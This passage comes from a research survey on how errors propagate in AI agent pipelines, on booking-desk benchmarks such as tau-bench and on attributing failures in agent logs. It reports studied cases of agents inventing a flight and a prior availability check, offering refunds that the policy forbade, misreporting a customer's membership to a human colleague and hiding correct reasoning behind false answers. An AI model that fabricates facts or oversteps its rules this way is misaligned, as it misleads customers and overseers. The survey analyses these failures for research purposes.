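Tests with two separate detectors confirmed that the errors became harder to find. GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, caught 72.0% of the errors in the Researcher's text and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared numbers with the correct data caught 91.9% and 67.1% at the same two stages. Most of the decline came early, when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations.

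However, the change of form did not hide most of the errors. At least one of the detectors caught 70.5% of the planted errors at every stage. Neither detector caught 23.7% of them in the final report, though some of those may no longer have been there. In another version of the chain, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, about 39% of the planted errors were gone by the end.

The escape probabilities come from a version with a check at each of the three handovers. Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, which means that the chance of escaping the next check depends only on the error's current state. The chance of escaping all three is then the product of the three figures:

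0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

In the paper's own results, 23.1% of the errors got past all three checks, more than twice the predicted share. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and adding the other two raised the total to only 76.9%. All three checks compared numbers with the same data in the same way, so an error that got past the first usually got past the others too.

Turning a figure into prose does make an error harder to find, but probably by much less than the 89.3% suggests. Singh and Pawar take that figure to mean that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are part of the prose. But the margins of error around the escape probabilities suggest that each one is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that an earlier check had already caught and the next agent had corrected. In the version without checks between agents, a very similar program still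 found 65.0% of the errors in the Writer's prose.

With checks at every handover, 16.2% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 60.7% without checks and 58.4% with a single check at the end. The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the early checks passed corrections on, while the final check could only flag an error and no later agent could correct the report. The result is still good evidence for checking a fact while it is still a plain figure, before anything depends on it.

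The program that planted the errors was designed to skip years, so the experiment contains nothing like the lookup of the 2022 conference. The program also could not plant a wrong city, because it created errors by shifting numbers by 15–40%.

### A chain in which errors became rarer

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1 by splitting it into single claims, comparing these with reference facts and asking a language model to judge them. A lower score is better, but a score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the claims were false.

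In the 250 chains with three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%, while 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. It deleted 11.4% and "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning it spoiled or removed something true. The researchers think such losses explain why accuracy fell along with the hallucination score.

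Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The averages for the three models exactly match those for the three positions, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The main result therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a third revision and how much from using LLaMA. In a smaller comparison that changed the order, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so revision probably does help, though by less than the main result suggests.

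In some chains, the researchers also planted false statements in an early answer to see whether later agents would keep, correct or amplify them. The paper gives no separate results for these chains. Its figures describe errors that the models made themselves.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because their agents do different jobs. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent sees the original question and all the earlier answers before rewriting the answer. If one agent makes a false statement about photosynthesis, the next has probably learned enough about the subject in training to correct it. In the financial chain, the Analyst has to use the cost the Researcher supplied and can't check it against the filing, which it has never seen.

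The two studies also measure different things. Jamshidi and colleagues average over all the claims in an answer, so their score can improve while one serious error remains. Singh and Pawar follow particular errors to the end.

A booking is more like the financial chain, because no later step is meant to work out again where the conference is. Unlike that chain, though, a booking agent usually still has the user's request in its context, which could help it notice that it looked up the wrong year. This helps less with a wrong city, because a request to "book my trip to NeurIPS 2023" doesn't mention New Orleans.

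The agents in both papers only wrote text for another agent or a reader, and none of them booked, paid for or changed anything.

### False results from tools

Other experiments plant the error in an agent's use of tools, which is closer to booking. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), researchers stopped agents partway through a task and inserted a mistake, such as the wrong tool, an empty argument or a wrong value, to see whether the agent would correct it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reports that earlier researchers gave models a faulty calculator and found that the models often accepted its wrong answers. It also describes a benchmark called ToolMaze, in which agents recovered least often when a corrupted result came with no error message.

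Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how much the type of false answer matters. They let 14 models search the web to answer factual questions, and rewrote the search results to contain a false answer. Some false answers were outdated or easy to confuse with the truth, such as Olaf Scholz for Germany's chancellor after he had left office. Others were invented names or implausible numbers, and some were unrelated to the question.

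On average, the models adopted 68.0% of the once-true or easily confused answers, 36.9% of the invented ones and 12.6% of the unrelated ones. They adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly. This is a concern for conference trips, since the city and dates can change every year.

Four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did better than this average, but in a smaller version of the test they still adopted about half of the false answers that had once been true or were easily confused with the correct one. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer in 33–40% of cases. Some models in the study produced written reasoning that cast doubt on the search result and even contained the correct answer, but their final reply gave the user the false one without a warning.

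Yang and colleagues also ran 54 tasks in which six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. With correct tools, the models got over 98% right. When both the lookup and the calculator returned false values, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%. Because both tools were wrong, the experiment does not show how much a false lookup alone would have lowered accuracy.

The web-search test was also hard to pass. Each question had one fixed false answer, so an agent that searched again could get the same answer back. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) is fairer in this respect. It changes what a tool returns but not the underlying data, so in the tests with a single false result the agent can still find the truth another way.

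*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared silent and loud errors at the same point in a task. The researchers recorded each step of nine workflows that an e-commerce business already used. They then gave an agent the record up to a certain point, with a correct value, a plausible wrong value (a silent error) or an obvious failure (a loud error) in the same place, and let it continue. In a silent error, for example, a tool that should describe a user's interests as "local sports" might return "blockchain" because one of the football videos the user watched mentioned it.

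Across 167 such sets and ten recent models, agents succeeded roughly half as often with a silent error as with the correct value. Obvious failures did less harm. Many agents did not notice the bad value, some noticed it but did not request the data again, and some requested it again but did not use the corrected value in their final answer. When the researchers added a tool that prompted agents to check, they noticed more errors and repeated more requests, but completed only slightly more tasks correctly.

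RITE did not test outdated values, a kind of error that matters for trips, though it lists them among the possible silent errors. This was because an agent would need earlier or dated evidence to recognise an outdated value, and the agents in the study had none. The study also replaced every step that would have changed company data with a harmless imitation, so the agents never had to deal with the consequences of a wrong action.

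### When the error is already in the booking

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents whose actions do change something, though only in a simulation. They paused an agent mid-task and saved both its history and the state of the simulated world. They could then edit either one and have GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there.

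One of their experiments used everyday apps with a shared database. After the agent made a change, the researchers controlled whether the change was in the database and whether the agent's history contained a message of success or failure.

| What is in the database | Tasks completed after a success message | Tasks completed after a failure message |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
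| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

False success messages and false failure messages both did harm. In a booking, the top left figure corresponds to an agent that receives a hotel confirmation for a room nobody reserved and moves on to the taxi. The bottom right figure corresponds to an agent that reads that the booking failed when the room is actually reserved, so it might book another. The researchers repeated the test with six more models, and for most of the eight, the value of a success message clearly depended on whether it was true. However, the two messages were not equally informative, because only the failure message stated outright whether any data had changed.

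The other experiment started from mistakes that agents had made themselves. Each agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan, such as the meals and venues for a week. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 of these cases and gave the next model the correct value, either by adding a note that explained the mistake or by rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value from the start. The wrong value stayed in the plan with both methods.

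With the note, the model got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The correct value was in the text both times, but the rewritten history contained no sign that anything needed fixing. An assistant could create the same situation if it summarised a long conversation and replaced "Vancouver" with "New Orleans" while the Vancouver hotel was still booked. It would do better to record the mistake in the summary and note that the booking still needs changing.

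The researchers chose these situations, so the percentages do not show how often they arise. They also arise without tampering. In the original runs, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and 393 of those plans still held a wrong value that the software had confirmed. The models that took over had only 24 steps and used all of them in 71% of cases, so some might have repaired more with more steps. They were also continuing another model's work, and an agent may treat its own mistakes differently.

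## Simulated booking desks and what they reveal

Experiments with planted errors show what happens after an agent receives a wrong value. To find out which errors agents make on their own, researchers give them ordinary requests at a simulated booking desk. The flights, customers and payments are fictional, and a program can inspect every change the agent makes.

### How the airline test works

The best-known simulated booking desk is the airline part of τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released in 2024. The agent has tools to read and change a database of flights, reservations and customer profiles. It also has a written policy with rules such as when a ticket can be cancelled. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one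 that the correct actions would have produced.

OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, has a results page for the test's second version. The page, *τ²-Bench* (2026), explains the scoring with real runs. In one task, a customer called Omar Rossi wants to upgrade a reservation from basic economy to economy, replace the passenger's name with his own, and add three checked bags. GPT-5.1 found the right reservation among several, confirmed the details and made all three changes. The scoring program then carried out the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database, found that it matched the copy GPT-5.1 had changed, and gave the run full marks.

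Some tasks require the agent to state a certain figure. GPT-4o mini correctly downgraded five reservations but told the customer that this saved $14,965, when the correct figure was $23,553, so it failed the task. In other tasks the agent should make no changes, because the policy forbids what the customer wants. An agent passes these if the database ends up unchanged, so, as OpenRouter points out, an agent that refused every request would pass them.

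The runs also show that an explicit error message does not always lead a model to correct its mistake. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, sent the same reservation change five times, although the booking system rejected it each time for having the wrong number of passengers. GPT-4o mini repeated a rejected payment dozens of times, until it reached the 200-step limit.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

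τ-bench also tests whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it again. Its measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts. The first always completes eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two, so its pass^4, the chance of completing the same task in all four attempts, is 80%. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who books a single trip has the same chance of success with either agent. A company whose customers keep making the same few requests would find the first much easier to work with, because the company could learn which requests to keep away from the agent.

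In the original tests in 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the online shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop, the average chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some of them reliably.

Scores are now much higher. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the test into Japanese, and Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.7% in Japanese and 87.3% in English. GPT-5.1 had the top score on OpenRouter's list of 3 December 2026, at 80.0%, and the first sixty entries were within about seven points of each other. OpenRouter uses a different model to play the customer, which alone can change the scores.

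At this level, faults in the test matter about as much as faults in the agents. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test lists problems in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and keys that contradict the airline's policy. Developers have since repaired many tasks, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, it scored 95.1% in English.

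They also found that the scoring wrongly left out runs in which a model kept sending empty or malformed replies, instead of counting them as failures. This gave Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, an airline score of 93.3%, although half of its 150 runs had ended with an empty reply. The corrected score was 28.7%.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, failed 16 of its 150 runs in the Japanese airline test. Yano and colleagues used another model to diagnose the failures, and it attributed seven to the agent, five to the customer and four to the test itself. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) tested agents with simulated customers who were annoyed, anxious or otherwise emotional, and who could leave if the agent wasted their time. GLM-5.3 had an average pass^3 of 66.5% when one model played the customers and 31.7% when another did. A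 single score is therefore a poor guide to how the agent would do with real travellers, who differ from one another at least as much as two models do.

Sierra has responded to the high scores with harder tests. One of them, from March 2026, requires the agent to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. Sierra reported that GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of these tasks on the first try, with a pass^4 of 9.3%. Even when agents were given the right documents, the best result was about 40%. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) requires an AI to build a customer service agent from a company's records and existing code. The finished agents passed at most 23.9% of their conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents designed by experts.

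TravelPlanner, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, tests a whole itinerary instead of a change to one reservation. The agent receives a request with cities, dates and a budget, looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights in a fixed dataset, and writes a plan for each day. A program checks whether everything in the plan exists in the dataset, whether each day's activities are in the city where the traveller is that day, and whether the plan meets the user's limits on things like cost and room type. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint. GPT-4's plans passed in 0.6% of cases, but that result is too old to be a guide to current models. The city check would catch a Vancouver hotel in a New Orleans trip, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can find out where a conference is, because the request names the destination.

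### Successes that hid a mistake

A matching database shows that the agent made the right changes, but not what it told the customer or whether the customer agreed on the basis of correct information. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined this at Amadeus, which makes booking software for airlines and travel agencies.

The researchers ran the airline and shop tasks four times each with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then read every transcript and compared what the agent had seen, said and done. The examples below come from airline runs that received full marks.

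| What has to agree | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Tool results and what the agent said | A flight left at 23:00, but the agent told the customer 5:00 PM |
| The policy and what the agent said about it | The agent claimed that customers could cancel free of charge for 48 hours |
| The policy and what the agent did | The agent changed a destination from LaGuardia to JFK, which the policy forbids |
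| What the agent said and what it did | The customer agreed to a transfer to a human, but the agent never made it |

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. They called a run a *corrupt success* if it passed the original test but failed any of the six checks. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that passed the original test were corrupt successes, depending on the model and the type of task. The airline results were as follows:

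| Model | Passed the original test | Passed without a violation | Passed all four times | Passed all four times without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

In the shop, GPT-5's pass^4 fell from 58% to 24%, which was still the best result in the study. Mistral had passed more shop tasks than Kimi, but it came last once violations counted.

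Many of the violations did not involve wrong flights or dates. Among the corrupt successes in the airline tasks, GPT-5 misreported data in 2 of 32 cases, Kimi in 8 of 36 and Mistral in 27 of 63. Most of the others involved the airline's rules, for instance an offer of compensation that the customer was not entitled to. The 78% therefore doesn't measure how often a booking assistant gives wrong travel details, and the models differ too much for a single estimate to be very useful.

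One of Mistral's corrupt successes was the task with Omar Rossi's three changes. The agent estimated the new fare at $200 without looking it up, subtracted an old fare of $131, and told the customer that the upgrade would cost $69, which he agreed to pay. The new fare was actually $340, and the system charged $209. All three changes were correct, so the run received full marks. Cao and colleagues say that the agent also made up the $131, because the payment record showed $161. But $340 minus $131 is the $209 that the system charged, so the old fare may well have been right. The guess of $200 is enough to explain why the customer agreed to the wrong price.

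Afterwards, the agent openly reported the $209, and the simulated customer went on to ask about bags. A human would probably have objected, so the simulation can make an error seem more likely to go unchallenged than it would be in practice. Even so, the objection would have come after the money had left the gift card.

In one run, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5, acting as the agent, looked up the profile, which showed a regular membership, but then described the customer as a Gold member in its summary when it transferred the case to a human colleague. The error could have spread further, because the colleague would have had good reason to think that the agent had checked the membership. The run passed because the test ended at the transfer, with the database unchanged.

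These results depend on GPT-5's judgement, including its judgement of its own runs. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of the errors it reported by hand and confirmed 89.3%. They also read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with GPT-5 in about 94–95% of cases. These checks show that false alarms were fairly rare, but not how many violations GPT-5 missed. The human reviews are also not always consistent. In one transcript they treat refusing insurance after booking as correct, but in another they say the agent invented the same rule.

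All three models date from 2025. Newer models score much higher on the original test, but those scores come from the same database comparison, so they don't show whether hidden violations have also become rarer.

### The flight that no search had returned

Cao and colleagues' clearest example of an invented fact comes from a task about a customer, Sophia Taylor. She wants to cancel her $128 basic economy ticket for a 20 May flight from Charlotte to Phoenix because of a family emergency. She has no insurance, and the policy doesn't allow her to cancel or change the ticket. The task tests whether the agent follows the policy when she insists.

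Mistral's agent began well by looking up the reservation, the customer's profile and the status of both flights. It correctly told her that she could not get a refund. It then offered to cancel the ticket anyway and give her a $100 travel certificate as a gesture of goodwill, though the policy allowed neither.

She asked whether she could fly on 22 May instead. The agent replied "I checked the availability for May 22", offered flight HAT385 from Charlotte to Phoenix at 8:00 a.m. for an extra $20, and said she would have to cancel her existing ticket first. It had not searched for flights on that date, and it had made up the flight number, time and price.

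After a question about insurance, she gave in and asked the agent to cancel and issue the certificate. It summarised the request, with a refund of $0, and asked for a final "yes", which she gave. The conversation then ended with the database unchanged, and the run received full marks.

If the agent had gone on, the order of its steps would have mattered. The attempt to book HAT385 would presumably have failed, since the flight did not exist, but this obvious error would have come only after the cancellation. The customer would have lost a valid ticket for $128 without getting a replacement seat. Searching for the flight before cancelling would have avoided this.

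Cao and colleagues also count the agent's broken promise to cancel as a violation. That seems unfair, because the simulated customer's last message contained both the "yes" and the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent had no turn left in which to act. They recognise the same problem in one of GPT-5's runs of this task.

In that run, GPT-5 refused to cancel the ticket, change it or add insurance. It then searched for flights on 22 May and found real ones. The customer chose a connection through LaGuardia for $186, including insurance, and confirmed. Again the conversation ended before the agent could book. GPT-5 had earlier made the mistake of trying to transfer the customer to a human after she had refused this, but its offer was genuine and within the rules. The original test still gave it the same mark as an agent that invented a flight, and would have failed it for making the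 booking, because the answer key specifies an unchanged database.

### Misread results and misheard codes

The departure at 23:00 that became 5:00 PM shows that an agent can receive the correct value and still pass on a wrong one. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) studied this step separately. They collected real responses from online services, most of them for hotels, hotel rooms, car rentals and aircraft seats, and asked 15 models 1,298 questions about them. The models only had to find the answer in the data, without choosing a tool or holding a conversation.

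GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 77%. The responses averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service, and their length made the task harder. When the researchers lengthened a response from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word), GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. The models also did better when the answer was near the end of the list. A booking agent with the same weakness would be more likely to misread the first hotel in its search results than the last.

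Some questions required looking up a single value, while others required filtering or combining entries. Every model answered the harder questions more accurately by writing a short program than by reading the data itself, though most models did better on single values by reading. An agent that has to find the cheapest room with free cancellation should therefore probably write a program. The models are now old, and the strictest scoring marked some correct answers wrong because of their phrasing, but accuracy was well below 90% even under the most lenient scoring.

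On phone calls, many voice agents turn speech into text before a language model reads it, so a name or code can be wrong before it reaches the model. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios, including calls to rebook a flight. They chose scenarios with names and confirmation codes that are easy to mishear. A transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code scores almost perfectly on the usual measure, which counts wrong words, but the code is useless. They also checked the agent's spoken replies, because a system can have the right code in its text and pronounce it wrongly.

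Most systems handled many scenarios accurately in some runs but not in all. For the typical system, the share of scenarios with at least one accurate run was 44 percentage points higher than the share in which every run was accurate. In a check of four systems, Bogavelli and colleagues also had to repeat 12% of the conversations because the simulated caller had made a mistake, usually by departing from its instructions.

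Sierra found that most trouble in its own voice test began when the agent had to identify the caller. After a misheard name or email, Sierra wrote, "everything downstream fails". This error cascade is fairly easy to notice, because the agent can't find the customer and the call gets stuck. A misheard date would be more dangerous, because the 13th and the 30th sound alike and a flight search accepts both. *τ-Voice*, the paper on Sierra's test, reports that with background noise and a range of accents, voice agents kept only 30–45% of the ability that agents show in text.

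### The year, and facts outside the database

None of these tests puts the agent in quite the same position as ExploreLLM, which had to find out where NeurIPS 2023 would take place. The airline policy in τ-bench gives the agent the current date, 15 May 2024, and the flights on sale are close to that date, so the agent has to handle dates correctly but does not have to work out which year the customer means. When researchers at Princeton University selected 26 sound tasks from the original 50, one reason they dropped tasks was that the request referred to past dates and so could not be carried out. This is sensible for a fair test of customer service, but it also removes a situation that could show whether an agent notices that a date has passed or moves it to another year without saying so.

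The same is true of places. The simulated customer knows where they want to go, and the database is small and correct. Some knowledge of the world still helps, as when a customer asks about a trip from New York to Chicago and the reservation starts in Newark. But the tests don't include conferences that move to another city, company websites that show last year's dates, or travellers who remember the wrong week. When a customer does make a false claim, as with the Gold membership, the correct answer is in the database. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can change a reservation according to the rules, but it is hardly any evidence that the agent would send someone to the right city for a conference.

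A simulated desk could test this with fairly small changes. The customer would ask for a trip to a conference without naming the city. The agent would have a search tool that returned pages for several years, some with copied or outdated dates, and the airline would sell seats to every city on those pages. The scoring could stay the same, because a ticket to Vancouver and a ticket to New Orleans leave different entries in the database.

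## Logs of agent runs and the search for the first error

After a trip has gone wrong, a developer can search the agent's log for the step that introduced the error. This search is called *attribution*. The log records what the agent wrote, the tool calls it made and the results it received. If the agent had the wrong city from the start but the developer blames the hotel search, the developer will fix the wrong part. Unlike runs with planted errors, most logs contain mistakes that the agents made on their own, so nobody knows beforehand which step introduced them.

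### Which step to blame

The usual definition is counterfactual. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, start from a run with a wrong result, replace one step with a correct version, and let the agent continue from there. If the result is now right, the step is a candidate. The guilty step t* is the earliest candidate:

t* = min { t : the run ended wrong, but ends right after a correction at step t }

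A log of the NeurIPS 2023 trip might have four steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Result after correcting only this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes that the conference is in Vancouver | Flight and hotel both in New Orleans |
| 2 | Picks a flight from London to Vancouver | Flight to New Orleans, hotel in Vancouver |
| 3 | Picks a hotel near the Vancouver convention centre | Flight to Vancouver, hotel in New Orleans |
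| 4 | Pays for both | Depends on what a correct step 4 would be |

Correcting step 4 also fixes the trip if the correct step is to check the city first and start again, but not if it is to pay for exactly what the agent had picked. In both cases, step 1 is the step at fault because it comes first.

The table assumes that the agent would keep relying on step 1. But an agent with a flight to New Orleans might notice the mismatch and look for a hotel there. It might also make a separate mistake with the dates, and then correcting step 1 would save the trip only if the agent got the dates right the second time. A correction therefore has some probability of working, and measuring that probability means running the agent again many times. The annotators for AgentHallu instead judged whether a correction would have worked by reading the logs. When a step only repeated an earlier error, they traced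 the error back to its source.

### What models found in 693 logs

AgentHallu contains 693 logs, averaging 7.6 steps each, from seven agent systems. The tasks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. Of the 693 runs, 443 ended with a wrong answer. Thirteen models read each log and had to decide whether the answer was wrong and, if so, which step first went wrong.

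Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the right step in 41.1% of the wrong runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 identified the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Its overall score rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first error, but this took more than three times as much input.

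Liu and colleagues sort the errors into planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use. Three kinds are especially relevant to bookings.

Some planning errors are invented facts. In one run, an agent asked to identify a publisher guessed "Elsevier" in its opening plan and based its searches on that guess. An agent that assumes Vancouver before looking anything up makes much the same error. Qwen3-32B, acting as judge, placed the error at step 4, where the agent stated its conclusion, instead of step 1, where it made the guess. On average, the five commercial models found the right step for 26.9% of planning errors.

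Tool-use errors include wrong arguments and missing, unnecessary or conflicting tool calls. An agent passes a wrong argument if, for example, it correctly identifies New Orleans as the conference location but searches for flights to MSP, which is Minneapolis, instead of MSY. The commercial models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors, not far above the 7.2% for guessing, and GPT-5 scored only 4.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that these errors are hard to find because a judge has to keep track of what each tool call changed.

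Users can also introduce errors. In one run, a user told the agent that a rockhopper penguin in a video was a king penguin, and the agent accepted this without checking. DeepSeek-V3.1 attributed the error to step 10, which gave the final answer, although the false claim had entered at step 8. The commercial models did better on this category, at 47.9%. If a traveller remembered the wrong week, the same method would identify the step where the agent accepted the date, but not whether the agent should have checked it.

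### A set that is hard by design

The logs behind these scores are not typical. Liu and colleagues removed runs with only one or two steps. They also removed runs that ended without an answer, because those failures are easy to spot. They then had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judge the remaining logs, and dropped those on which all four fully agreed.

This last filter removed the logs that all four models had judged correctly or had misjudged in the same way. In every remaining wrong run, at most three of the four could have named the right step. All four were also among the thirteen models tested, so their average score could hardly have exceeded 75%, however good they were. The figures are more useful for comparing kinds of error than for predicting how often a model would find the faulty step in an ordinary booking log.

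Before discussing their answers, human annotators agreed on which step caused the failure in 77.9% of cases. They had more help than the models, including the correct answer, a worked solution and language models' suggestions about which step was at fault. Those suggestions may have raised their agreement, so the figure is not directly comparable with the models' scores. But agreement was highest on tool-use tasks, at 85.4%, where the models did worst, so the models' trouble with wrong arguments in tool calls is unlikely to come mainly from vague labels.

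With other failures, experts may disagree about which step was the cause. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they disagreed about how the agent should have approached the task. The researchers conclude that models did badly in earlier tests largely because those tests accepted only one answer. When they sampled a model's answer several times, the model found many of the steps that different experts had marked.

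Developers could disagree in the same way about the four-step log. One may blame the guess in step 1, while another may think a first guess is harmless and blame step 4, where the agent paid without checking it. Under the rule that the earliest candidate counts, the answer is step 1, but step 4 may still be the better place for a repair.

### Running the agent again

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested attribution by actually restarting agents. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restored its files to their state after various steps, and let it continue with fresh random choices, about 331 times per run. The share of continuations that succeed after step t is an estimate of V(t), the agent's remaining chance of success. The responsibility of step t is the part of the original chance that was lost there:

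responsibility(t) = ( V(t−1) − V(t) ) / V(0)

In a failed run, these shares add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a booking agent gets 80% of such trips right. After it writes "Vancouver" in step 1, its chance of success falls to 12% rather than zero because it may still come across the right city. Picking the flight lowers the chance to 8%, picking the hotel leaves it there, and paying brings it to zero. Step 1 then has 85% of the responsibility, the flight 5%, the hotel none and the payment 10%.

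In 30 of the 47 real runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, usually when the agent was only reading files and had adopted a wrong idea before changing anything.

Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, also read the logs and named the step they judged to be the first mistake. Only 7 of their 162 answers matched the step where the chance of success fell most. In about two thirds of the answers, the chance of success did not fall at the named step. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten annotated steps that Shen and colleagues tested.

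This is strong evidence that such labels are a poor guide to where to restart an agent. It is weaker evidence that the labels are wrong under the counterfactual definition, because V compares a step with what the same agent usually does at that point. If an agent writes "Vancouver" nearly every time, its chance of success is already low before step 1, so V hardly drops when it makes the mistake, even though correcting the city would save the trip.

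The method is also hard to transfer to live bookings. Shen and colleagues could restore a set of files exactly, and they dropped runs that did not replay the same way. But fares and room availability change by the hour, and paying for a hotel 331 times would be too expensive. A simulated booking desk would avoid both problems.

### Early errors and late ones

The coding runs suggest that the decisive error comes early. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in some deep research agents, which search the web in many rounds and then write a report. They split each log into single claims and actions and compared the claims with the web pages the agent had found. In three systems, the logs were detailed enough to trace later errors back to earlier source errors. More than 57% of the source errors in the Gemini and OpenAI systems fell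 in the first third of the run. An open-source system from Salesforce had more late errors, with over 40% in the last third. Switching its model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on 20 tasks barely changed this, so the pattern probably depends more on how the system organises its work than on the model.

Zhan and colleagues inferred the links without rerunning any agent. They linked two false claims if a language program that judges whether one sentence implies another found that the earlier claim clearly implied the later one. To link a false claim to a later action, they had a language model judge whether the action relied on the claim. They call each link a "potential dependency", which is about as much as the method can support. For example, if an agent writes that a conference is in Vancouver and later that it is in Canada, the first claim implies the second. But the agent may have taken both from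 the same outdated page, in which case correcting the first would not have prevented the second.

The early peak may also be due partly to how source errors are defined. An error counts as a source only if it leads to a later error, and an early error has more steps after it in which that can happen. Suppose errors arise evenly throughout a run, and the chance that one leads to another is proportional to the number of steps left. The first third would then contain 5/9 of the source errors, or about 56%, even though errors were no more common there. That is almost the figure for Gemini and OpenAI. The early peak is consistent with early errors spreading further, but it does not show that agents make more mistakes at the start.

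Between 0.2% and 1.8% of all planned actions relied on an earlier false claim, depending on the system. This is low, given that Zhan and colleagues chose tasks that tended to produce false claims. But the 20 logs they checked by hand had about 155 actions each, so a rate of 1% would still mean one or two such actions per run. In a booking, one is enough to cause harm if it is the payment.

They also found that the agents relied much more on pages from early searches, even when later searches found more relevant ones. So an agent could rely on an outdated conference page that it finds first over the official page that it finds ten minutes later.

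In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many more late errors. In 1,243 failed runs by agents searching the web for the answer to a difficult question, 45.9% of the critical errors fell in the last third of the run. They marked one critical error in every failed run, whether or not other errors followed from it, so the arithmetic that skews counts towards early sources does not apply. The task also differed, because these agents had to choose among the possible answers they had collected, and they often chose badly. In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer was in the pages they had retrieved.

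The source error has no typical position, because it depends on when the agent settles the fact that matters. For a conference trip, the agent normally settles the city and year at the start. In a search for the cheapest hotel with free cancellation, the critical error is more likely to come near the end, when the agent compares its results. The agents also rarely stopped after the critical error. Liang and colleagues found that they made 16.7 more tool calls on average.

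### Newer models and better methods

AgentHallu tested models from 2024 and 2025. Several later studies used newer ones, but on different logs.

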